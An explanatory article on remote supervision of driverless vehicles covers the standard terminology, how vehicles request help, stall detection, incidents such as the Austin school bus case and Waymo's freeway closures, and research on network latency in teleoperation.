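# Remote human supervision of autonomous vehicles and the detection of stalled vehicles

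## What remote supervision is and what counts as a stall

Remote supervision of autonomous vehicles means that people in another location support driverless cars, shuttles and trucks over a wireless network. These remote operators answer requests from a vehicle's software, watch for trouble, occasionally steer, and send help when a vehicle has stopped and cannot go on. In an ordinary taxi, the driver does this work. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes remote operation as a way to get vehicles through traffic situations that human drivers can handle and current software cannot.

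Much of the difficulty of remote supervision is noticing that a vehicle needs help, because a stalled car looks the same on an operator's map as a car waiting at a red light.

### Fleets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the field in the United States. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, added a reported interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. In Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), an enthusiast site counted 1,302 Tesla robotaxis on the Texas state register on 11 November, against 1,297 for Waymo. Tesla's working fleet is harder to size, because a registered vehicle may not be in service and may still carry a safety person. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering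 wheel, had carried more than a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas by November, according to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). The only figure for its vehicles is a cap of 2,500 a year, reported by Popa (2026) in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*.

The Chinese operators are of similar size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its quarterly results notice, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide reported more than 2,300 robotaxis a month later, among about 4,100 highly automated vehicles of all kinds, in its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). For Baidu's service, Apollo Go, 杨 (2026)
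gave distance instead of vehicle numbers in *百度Q3财报*, reporting about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter, or some 370,000 a day. The counts for Waymo, Tesla, Pony AI and WeRide add up to a little over 10,000, but this total is rough because it mixes registered with operating vehicles and may include some with a safety person aboard.

How often these vehicles need a person is not public. Seven American companies answered questions about their remote workers for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, but all declined to disclose how often those workers step in. The safety engineer Koopman calls such sessions frequent in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* but gives no figure.

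### A blocked lane, from stop to restart

This example is invented, but its steps come from systems that companies and researchers have described. A robotaxi turns into a narrow street where a removal van blocks the lane. The car's perception software locates and classifies the van, and a prediction module estimates where the van will be in the next few seconds. A behaviour planner then picks from a set of predefined actions, such as waiting or overtaking. Overtaking would mean crossing a solid centre line, which the planner's rules forbid, so the car stops behind the van.

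The van does not move. The car's software sends a request to an operations centre, along with camera images and a simplified picture of the objects around the car. An operator opens the request, sees two people carrying a sofa, and concludes that the van will be there for some time. The oncoming lane is empty, so the operator marks a few points on the screen that lead around the van. The workstation joins them into a path and sends it to the car. The car's software checks the path against its sensors, adjusts it, and controls the steering and brakes throughout as the car drives around the van and on to its destination.

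Companies divide this work in different ways. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) describes the designs of the time. Nissan's vehicle brought itself to a safe stop, then streamed its sensor data to a "mobility manager", who sent back a path or lane to follow. Zoox's operators could suggest a path or label an object. Argo AI's operators could only authorise an action that the software had recommended.

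### The terms of SAE J3016

The engineering society SAE International maintains the field's standard vocabulary in a document called J3016. Its scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and the term *automated driving system* (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5. An ADS performs the whole *dynamic driving task*: steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and using lights and signals. It does so within an *operational design domain*, the conditions its makers built it for, such as certain streets in certain weather.

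When the ADS fails or leaves that domain, either a human or the ADS itself must bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 describes as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A Level 3 system can rely on a human for this, but at Levels 4 and 5, the relevant levels for robotaxis, the ADS must do it alone. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles often bring themselves to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach a remote operator in time.

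J3016 defines *remote assistance* as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a person at a distance, "to facilitate trip continuation when the ADS encounters a situation it cannot manage". The ADS keeps driving throughout, so the person does not have to respond in real time, as Bogdoll and colleagues note. *Remote driving* is the "real-time performance of part or all of" the driving task by a remote driver, including braking, steering and acceleration. The removal van was a case of remote assistance. Tesla told the senator's office that it also permits remote driving, at up to 10 miles per hour.

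Shi and colleagues distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by which stage of the driving software receives the operator's input: sense, plan or act. Input to the act stage, which consists of the controllers and actuators, is remote driving, while input that goes only to sensing or planning is assistance, even if the operator gives it with a steering wheel. In their example, a car has stopped in front of a shadow or road marking that its software has classified as an obstacle. An operator could turn a wheel to show whether to go around or over it, and the software could use that input only as information about the object.

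Many researchers add a third category, *remote monitoring*, which means watching vehicles to notice problems even when no request has come. Shi and colleagues instead treat monitoring as something that precedes or accompanies the other two forms of remote operation, reasoning that people monitor well only when they know what to look for. In their scheme, monitoring is optional while a vehicle stays within its design domain, so nobody needs to watch during much of its ordinary driving. Monitoring becomes mandatory when an assistant has sent the vehicle somewhere its own software would not have gone.

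### Six roles

Koopman sorts the work done by remote workers into six roles, each with a remote and an on-site version. He argues that the usual debate over whether a remote worker is an "assistant" or a "driver" focuses on the wrong question.

| Role | Task | Remote example | On-site example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering | Driver at a distant console | Driver in a conventional car |
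| Supervisor | Watches the automation and steps in when necessary | Person with a video feed and a stop button | Driver of a car with automatic lane-following |
| Decider | Answers a specific request from the automation | Worker who identifies the colour of a traffic light | Occupant who approves a lane change |
| Responder | Handles an incident outside normal operation | Worker who plans a way out for a stuck vehicle | Crew that travels to a crash |
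| Standby | Stays ready to take up another role | Pool of staff in a call centre | Mobile team, or a gig worker who shuts a door left open |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps vehicles fit for use | Technician who assesses a warning during a trip | Depot staff who charge and clean |

One person may fill several of these roles in a shift, but the duties differ, and the difference between the decider and the supervisor matters most for stalls. A decider waits for a request, and so has no reason to look at a vehicle until its automation detects its own difficulty. Koopman distinguishes the supervisor as the one who must notice the difficulty and intervene when needed, "even if the vehicle does not ask for help". He classes the typical robotaxi assistant as a decider and holds, against the industry, that deciders carry responsibility for safety. An operation staffed only with deciders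 can therefore answer every request promptly and still miss a car whose software has not detected that it is stuck. Adding supervisors would close that gap in principle, at a staffing cost that depends on how many vehicles each can watch.

A decider handles definite questions, such as "Is it safe to cross the line here?" The responder takes over when the request has no definite question and amounts to "what now?" Koopman calls this an incident and does not regard it as routine. In his view, a vehicle inside its intended environment should never get stuck, so a stuck vehicle points either to circumstances that forced it out of that environment or to a gap in its design.

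### Stalled, waiting and slow

A vehicle is *stalled* when it will not resume useful progress without action from outside. A car that has stopped because it mistook a road marking for an obstacle is a clear case, since the marking will not move out of its way.

A vehicle is *waiting* when it has stopped for a temporary condition, such as a red light or a closed level crossing, and will set off by itself once the condition ends. A *slow* vehicle is still making progress, but more slowly than expected. A robotaxi that creeps through the crowd outside a stadium and arrives twenty minutes late is slow the whole way, even during the moments when it stands still.

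A *silent stall* is a stall for which no alert has reached a person able to act. For example, the software in the road-marking case might misclassify the marking as the back of a queuing car. It would then select "wait", as it would in any traffic jam, and send no request because it had detected no problem. The stall would also be silent if the software sent a request but the connection failed or no one opened the message.

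None of these definitions mentions speed. A car is stalled rather than waiting if it would make no further progress without intervention, and no sensor measures that. A moving car can be stalled, for example if it circles the same block without getting closer to its passenger.

### Safety and liveness

The rule that a driverless car should stop when in doubt is meant to ensure safety, but it leaves out what computer scientists call liveness. In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished *safety* properties (something bad never happens) from *liveness* properties (something good eventually happens) in his work on the correctness of parallel programs. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave the general definitions in 1985. Their definitions treat one run of a system as an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on.

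- A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so by some definite point: there is a finite beginning s₀ … sₙ that no continuation can put right. "The car never hits anything" is of this kind, since a collision cannot be undone.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning s₀ … sₙ has at least one continuation that satisfies it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is of this kind. However long the car has stood, it might still set off.

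A controller that always holds the speed at zero will never drive into anything, so it satisfies "do nothing dangerous", at least as far as the car's own movement goes, but it never takes anyone anywhere. Stopping whenever the software's confidence is low is a milder version of the same policy. It works as long as the cause of the doubt goes away. If the cause is something that stays, such as paint on the road, the car can remain stopped indefinitely and still comply with the rule.

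J3016's definitions also separate safety from liveness. The minimal risk condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash, which is a safety aim, while the stated purpose of remote assistance is to continue the trip. An ADS can therefore reach a minimal risk condition exactly as the standard intends and be stalled from then on. Remote assistance restores liveness, provided someone learns that the vehicle has stopped.

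The formal definitions also explain why stalls are hard to detect. A collision happens at a definite moment, but no finite period of standing still proves a failure of liveness, because the car could still move off a second later. The usual solution is to set a deadline. "The car passes the next junction within ten minutes" is a safety property in the formal sense, because it can fail at a definite moment, and a simple program can check it. But somebody has to choose the deadline, and with this one a long freight train at a level crossing will set off a false alarm, while a real stall will go unreported until the ten minutes are up.

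Whether a stopped car is dangerous depends on where it stops. At the kerb of a quiet street it probably harms nobody. Just beyond a bend on a fast road, it forces the traffic behind to brake or swerve, and across the exit of a fire station it holds up people who have nothing to do with the trip. On a railway crossing, being stationary is itself the danger that a safety property should rule out. Under J3016, a minimal risk condition reduces risk but does not eliminate it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a related doubt about vehicles that pull over when they lose contact with their operators, because this plan assumes that the vehicle can get off the road without an operator's guidance.

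Deciding whether to move the vehicle can be even harder after a collision. Koopman gives the example of a person who may be trapped beneath a vehicle that has poor sensing under its body. Moving the vehicle out of the lane could injure that person further, and the crash may have damaged the sensors needed to decide whether to move. He therefore judges incident response by whether the decisions were reasonable and whether help came soon enough for the situation.

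## How a vehicle asks for help and how a remote person answers

In February and March 2026, seven companies sent Senator Markey replies that also describe how a vehicle and a remote operator exchange questions and answers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The others were May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Because the companies were describing their own systems, the replies show how each system should work but give little idea of how often it fails.

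### What triggers a request

Most requests start when the driving software cannot determine with enough confidence how to proceed. A sensor may be blocked, or the only free path may break a traffic rule, as Motional's *Smart Choices* explains. Aurora gives the example of an unusual road closure. May Mobility's cars send a request when they propose a manoeuvre outside the behaviour the company has approved in advance.

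Waymo sets a lower threshold for asking for help. Its cars send requests in ambiguous situations even when the software could confidently proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of these before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how often the cars depend on a person, and Waymo cited this practice as a reason to call the raw number immaterial.

At Motional, operators also step in when a car has stopped and does not start moving again. In a separate account, one of the company's roboticists described a car whose path through an intersection is blocked by another vehicle. The car connects to an operator once it becomes clear that the other vehicle is not moving. Neither account gives the waiting time. Tesla riders can also ask for help themselves, and they talk to the operator over a two-way audio link.

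The reasons vehicles ask for help change as the software improves. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. It credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. These shares do not show whether the total number of requests fell.

### What reaches the operator

A request normally goes to a pool of operators. Tesla's operators watch a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them. Waymo's system looks for an available agent certified for that type of request. Motional gives priority to crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles, then considers whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck, and whether it is just in a traffic jam.

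A Motional car sends its request with information about the situation and a proposed plan. Motional's agents can use the exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin. Zoox's operators see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and they also see the software's planned actions.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025) describes the order of events in teleoperation. Wolf and Diermeyer knew of no published description, so they first interviewed nine people with at least a year's experience of teleoperation and combined the answers into one process. The car detects a problem and notifies an operator while it brings itself to a safe state. The operator connects, assesses the scene and chooses a way to interact, which the car's software must approve. After the car resumes driving itself, the operator watches it for a while,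 ready to intervene, and then both disconnect. The interviews did not settle whether the operator should request the handover or the car should start it automatically.

Four of these experts also rated 57 possible screen elements for remote assistance, from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (nice to have) to 2 (necessary). During an intervention, the camera video, the car's speed, the mode of interaction and an indication of who is in control all scored 2. A confidence score for the software and an explanation of its behaviour both averaged less than 1. Four raters are too few to settle what a screen should show, but the low rating for the confidence score is worth questioning because, without one, an operator cannot distinguish a routine check from a case where the software had very high confidence in the opposite answer.

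### The forms of an answer

The operator's answer can take several forms, which give the person increasing influence over the car's movement:

- **A fact or a yes or no.** The operator identifies an object, reads a traffic signal or confirms that a seat is empty.
- **A choice of plan.** The software proposes one or more manoeuvres and the operator approves one. May Mobility and Motional both work this way.
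- **A path.** The operator draws a line or sets waypoints, and the software works out how to follow them. Motional, Waymo and Zoox allow suggested paths.
- **A discrete command.** Tesla's operators can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, change its destination, lock or unlock its doors, and reboot its systems.
- **Direct control.** Tesla's operators can drive the car themselves after every other option has failed.

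Tesla described direct control as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field worker. In one answer in its letter, Tesla wrote that an operator may take over when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, but in another it wrote that the car must be stationary.

Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo had not used the tool outside training. Under Shi and colleagues' distinction, whether the tool counts as remote driving depends on whether the prompt goes to the planning software or directly to the controls, which Waymo did not specify.

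The following comparison comes from the seven replies.

| Company | What the operator may do | How the ADS treats the answer | If no answer or connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Validates it; can reject, adjust or delay it | No description |
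| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Checks the surroundings again before moving | Moves to or stays in a safe position |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Overrides input that could create a risk | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Advise, send commands, drive at up to 10 mph | Checks connection and vehicle health; limits speed and acceleration | No description |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths, use the 2 mph tool | Uses or rejects it; refuses unsafe paths | Keeps driving until it can pull over |
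| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Determines whether and how to carry it out | Can pull over by itself |

### Waiting for the answer and checking it

While a request is open, a Motional car normally stands still or moves very slowly, and a Waymo car keeps making its own decisions. Waymo's agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. They spend most of that time reviewing the scene and responding, since the network accounts for only a fraction of a second.

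Even a few seconds can make an answer out of date. Motional gives the example of a pedestrian who steps off the kerb while the agent is drawing a path. The software then keeps the vehicle stopped, and the agent and the software have to produce another plan. Waymo referred the senator to a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it, and sets off once the road is clear. Waymo also tests this refusal function with every software release.

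In both examples, the car's own sensors can detect the physical obstacle, whatever the operator has said. A check for traffic rules is harder to build because the software must first establish the facts that determine whether a rule applies. Motional's software rejects any suggestion to drive over a kerb or across a parking lot, which it can recognise from the shape of the path. But whether a car may drive through a junction depends on the colour of the light, which may be what the operator was asked about.

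### Experiments with interfaces

Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, compared three ways of giving a car a path. Their 23 participants, aged 18 to 28 and new to remote operation, guided simulated cars through road works on a three-lane road. With *path planning*, they selected one of up to three routes that the car proposed. With *waypoint guidance*, they clicked a series of points, and with *trajectory guidance*, they drew the route by dragging the mouse. One to four cars sent requests at once, and participants had 120 seconds to get all the cars through. Each participant handled 30 requests.

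| Measure | Path planning | Waypoint guidance | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Task load, 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

Participants ranked the three methods in the same order. They missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and with four cars they missed by far the most when drawing trajectories. The average task load also rose, from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. The paper's satisfaction findings are inconsistent. Its abstract reports a lower satisfaction score for path planning, but its results section treats lower scores as better and ranks path planning first.

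Colley and colleagues explicitly assume that the car can still generate a usable route and lacks only the permission or confidence to take it. The advantage of path planning depends on this assumption, because an operator cannot choose a good plan if every plan on the screen is bad. The simulation also left out network delay. Some participants asked for a way to reverse, although the system already had one, so a recovery tool may be of little use if operators overlook it.

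Tener and Lanir's *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested an interface built on named commands, such as "Bypass from Left" for getting past a tree. According to Wolf and Diermeyer, the participants were 14 experts in remote operation, who clicked through a prototype over Zoom while describing their thoughts aloud. Sessions lasted 90 minutes on average. Each participant had to resolve three road scenarios, then resolve them again with different commands. Wolf and Diermeyer summarise the results as good usability and relatively positive acceptance, but note that the study could not separate the effects of individual screen elements.

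Wolf and Diermeyer tested two versions of a remote operator's screen with 36 people, who set waypoints on a series of photographs taken along about 50 metres of a residential street. One version displayed all its elements throughout, and the other hid some of them while the car drove itself. The reduced version scored 76.6 out of 100 for usability, against 68.5 for the full one, and the average time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds. But everyone used the full version first and then repeated the same scenario with the reduced one, so practice could explain much of the gain. Twelve of the 36 saw no difference between the two.

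These studies mainly measured speed, workload and opinions of the interface. They provide little evidence on the more basic problem of how often operators get the facts wrong when they look at the video.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. The weather was clear. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what happened next from video.

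An empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle then passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed in all, and none crashed.

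The NTSB's account is preliminary. The board has not determined a probable cause, and it has not reported what the agent's screen showed or how long the agent looked at it. A month before this case, Waymo had announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles for a software update after similar incidents with school buses. Austin's school district reported another one on 14 January.

The outcome is hard to reconcile with the companies' assurance that the ADS rejects unsafe advice. The car had correctly stopped, but the operator's answer led it to start moving again. In its reply to the senator five weeks later, Waymo wrote that its software refuses unsafe path suggestions. Citing confidentiality, it declined to describe crashes or near misses in which remote assistance had played a part.

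Waymo's statement may still be true if read narrowly. The agent in Michigan answered a factual question and did not suggest a path, and the lane ahead of the car was presumably clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing to reject. To identify the "No" as unsafe, the software would have needed enough evidence of its own that the bus was loading, but it had sent the prompt because it could not determine this with confidence.

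Software could still give its own evidence some weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after a "No" is

P(active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

A risk of about one in six would justify a second opinion or a longer wait. If the software had started at 50%, the same answer would have reduced the risk to 2%. Neither Waymo in its letter nor the NTSB in its preliminary account explained how the car weighed the agent's reply.

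An earlier case suggests the weakness extends beyond school buses. In January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command, as Koopman recounts in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though there were no reports of injuries.

### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

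The industry bases its position on a best practice published in 2023 by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of autonomous vehicle companies. As Koopman quotes it, remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task). Aurora, which led the work on the definitions, concludes that its operators only advise and that the automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against the best practice, including whether the work met the definition of remote assistance.

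When it comes to collisions, the companies have a good argument that a delay in the video matters less for a remote assistant than for a remote driver, and nothing in the Austin case contradicts it. If a child runs into the road, the car brakes on its own, so the assistant doesn't have to.

Koopman objects that a person who decides whether a bus is loading performs part of the driving task, even without a steering wheel, because that task includes identifying objects and reading signals. Some companies reply that their software asks for help only as an extra precaution. Koopman answers that asking is pointless unless the reply can change what the car does, and that a person whose reply can do so shares responsibility for the consequences.

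Koopman also objects that if the operator merely advises and the computer is responsible, no person answers for a bad decision, since a computer has no legal duty of care. He would hold the manufacturer liable and treat bad advice as a fault of the ADS that accepted it. He warns against blaming individual operators, who may have had a poor view and little time. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that advice is harmless.

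The Austin case supports Koopman's position on who performs the driving task, because the agent's single word determined whether the car obeyed a law that protects children. The AVSC's definition is still useful for separating advice from steering, but it gives no reason to treat advice as irrelevant to safety. This affects which licences and training the law should require for operators.

### When the car sends no request

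Remote assistance depends on the car asking for help, which Koopman calls its first serious safety concern. His example is a Cruise robotaxi that had struck a pedestrian. The car sent a crash alert to its operations centre, but its software misclassified the collision, and the car started to pull over without waiting for a reply. It dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath.

Waymo's repeated entries into freeway construction zones in 2026 may be another example. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news article. Waymo paused its freeway rides and then recalled its whole fleet of 3,871 vehicles. The recall report described more than a dozen such entries, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After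 A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Freedom Bunker quotes Waymo as saying that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving in July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris when another Waymo car tried to pass their vehicles, which they then had to use to block it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban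 in California*. On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, which covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

No remote operator is publicly known to have been involved in any of these freeway incidents, and Kelety, Potter and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mention none. The cars may still have sent requests, because the logs of remote sessions are in Waymo's databases. However, the first cause in the recall report would make a request unlikely, because software that has not recognised a construction zone would not register uncertainty about it. A trigger based on standing still would not have helped either, since the cars were moving.

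Waymo told the senator that its agents do not passively monitor cars to identify when they should intervene, so an agent would not have been expected to notice either. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS News that he saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

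## What delay and loss of connection do

A car that needs help depends on a mobile network to send its request to a remote operator and receive the answer. The operator's video shows the street as it was a moment earlier, and the street keeps changing while the answer travels back. How much the delay matters depends mainly on whether the operator is driving the car or advising it.

### Where the delay comes from

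In remote driving, the delay builds up in six steps:

1. The car's cameras record a frame, and its computer compresses it because raw video is too large for a mobile connection.
2. The network carries the video to the operations centre.
3. The workstation decodes the frame and displays it.
4. The operator notices something, decides what to do and moves the controls.
5. The network carries the command back to the car.
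6. The steering, brakes or motor respond.

Engineers call the total delay of the first three steps *glass-to-glass* latency because it runs from the camera lens to the screen. Most measurement methods focus on this delay, according to *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), although it is only part of the delay that a remote driver experiences.

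The network may account for little of the total delay. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, cite tests in which an open-source system had a glass-to-glass latency of 150 to 200 milliseconds (ms) over LTE, the 4G mobile standard. Using LTE instead of a local cable network accounted for only about 36 ms of that. Their own simulator took about 413 ms to show the result of a steering movement, although all its video ran on a single workstation. A real car's mechanics add further delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) recorded delays of up to 750 ms before the car carried out a steering command in a driving test over 5G, and its researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

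Mobile network performance also varies by place and from minute to minute. For the United States, Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite an average LTE latency of 82 ms in city driving and a report of values up to 358 ms. Commercial 5G networks mainly support fast downloads, but a remotely operated car needs to upload video quickly, according to *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles*, an article from CTS, a transport research centre at the University of Minnesota.

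### What the companies reported

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case latency. Aurora and Tesla gave neither. The other five gave one-way figures, shown here in milliseconds. A dash means the office's findings contain no number.

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---:|---:|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 | – |
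| Motional, operator to car | 80 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

These figures don't support a reliable ranking of the companies, which may not have measured the same steps. Waymo's figures cover only transmission and are medians, so half of its messages take longer. Motional's delays probably differ between the two directions because video is much larger than a short instruction.

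Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than network distance, since its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The senator's office replied that the higher latency of the overseas centres undermines this argument. The office is at least partly right, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. A direct cable of 11,000 km, roughly the distance from California to the Philippines, would add 55 ms each way, more than half of the 100 ms difference between Waymo's American and overseas centres.

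In remote assistance, most of the delay comes from the agent, as Waymo's answer times showed. If an answer takes eight seconds, for example, two network trips of 250 ms each account for only half a second. The rest is the agent's work, plus any wait for a free agent.

### Driving with an old picture

In 300 ms, a car travels about 1.3 m at 10 mph and about 4.7 m at 35 mph. If the video arrives 300 ms late, the remote driver sees the car that far behind its true position, and the car moves further before any command reaches it.

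Delay also makes steering less stable. When the car drifts left, the driver steers right, sees no response and steers further right. By the time the video shows the car responding, it has turned too far and the driver has to correct the other way.

People can cope with a fair amount of delay. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, analysed three simulator experiments in which 114 people drove through town and countryside and met hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The total delay ranged from 74 to 289 ms. Only three of the 88 participants who were not told about the delay mentioned it. Driving performance changed little, though in two of the experiments participants rated their control of the vehicle significantly lower at the longest delay. Everyone drove the same course several times, and many learned where the hazards were, which could have hidden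 some of the effect of the delay.

In a fourth experiment, 18 people remotely drove a real vehicle on a test track 36 km away, with delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed a change at 495 ms, though some attributed it to wind at the track. Preliminary results showed significantly higher mental demand and effort at that delay.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays on 25 people, who drove a simulated car past obstacles, road works and faulty signals. They added 100 or 300 ms to the simulator's own 413 ms delay and also varied the video quality. With the longer delay, drivers reversed their steering more often, and their crash rate was 2.29 times as high. But crashes were so rare that the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, which is compatible with fewer crashes as well as many more. The paper also reports large effects on the heart, but its results table shows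 both heart rate and the time between beats rising, when one should fall as the other rises.

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, had 20 people make a double lane change between traffic cones in a simulator, five times at each of seven delays from 0 to 900 ms. The average deviation from the ideal path was about the same up to 300 ms, about 20% higher at 400 ms, 60% higher at 500 ms and nearly four times as high at 900 ms. The researchers set the acceptable limit at 300 ms, although in their statistical comparison only 500 and 900 ms differed significantly from no delay. With 20 participants, the lack of a significant difference at 400 ms does not show that this delay is safe. At 900 ms people finished the course faster, apparently because they had given up on staying between the cones.

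Driving slowly reduces the effect of delay but does not remove it. In real-vehicle tests for *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), an operator without software assistance drove on a banked road at 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. With a delay of 500 ms, the car's inner wheel crossed the lane border by an average of 15 cm.

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) simulated remote driving with a lane-keeping program instead of a human driver. They ran the program 30 times at each of six levels of delay. It completed every route at the lowest level and 10% at the highest. Two pairs of levels had about the same video delay and differed only in command delay. Completion fell from 50% to 30% in the first pair, where measured command delay rose by about 75 ms, and from 37%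 to 10% in the second, where it rose by about 100 ms. These percentages are a poor guide to how human drivers would perform, because people can adapt in ways that a fixed program cannot, but the results suggest that fast video is not enough if the commands arrive late.

### Is there a safe limit?

In Jernberg and Andersson's summary, some studies of remote driving find that performance suffers when delay exceeds 170 ms, while others accept 250 or 300 ms, or even 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. Continuous driving seems unmanageable above 700 ms. *Transmission line latency*, a requirement from the VALU3S research project, allows 200 ms for video and 50 ms for commands on a remotely driven tow truck with a top speed of 5 km/h. At that speed, the truck covers about 35 cm in the combined 250 ms.

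The figures disagree partly because they measure different things. Jernberg and Andersson report the baseline round-trip delay for their real vehicle, Lim and colleagues report the delay they added to a simulator, and Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' "300 ms" was added to a delay that was already longer. The senator's office cites research in which 300 ms made remote driving dangerous, then lists the companies' one-way delays. A one-way delay of 250 ms would mean a round trip of 500 ms if both directions were equally slow. Tesla's missing figure matters most, because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how far a car would travel before a command took effect.

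The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance. A single number in milliseconds would probably not be very useful, because a stopped car covers no distance while it waits, and the age of the advice matters more than network speed. Advice to drive around a removal van may stay good for minutes, but advice that a traffic light is green can be wrong after a second. In eight seconds, a pedestrian can walk about 11 m. Zoox assured the senator in a letter that a car would not act on advice from stale video if the advice conflicted with reality. This check is weaker for traffic signals, as the Austin school bus case showed.

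The senator's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent in that case an outdated picture. A lag of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation, because three vehicles had passed the bus before the car sent its question.

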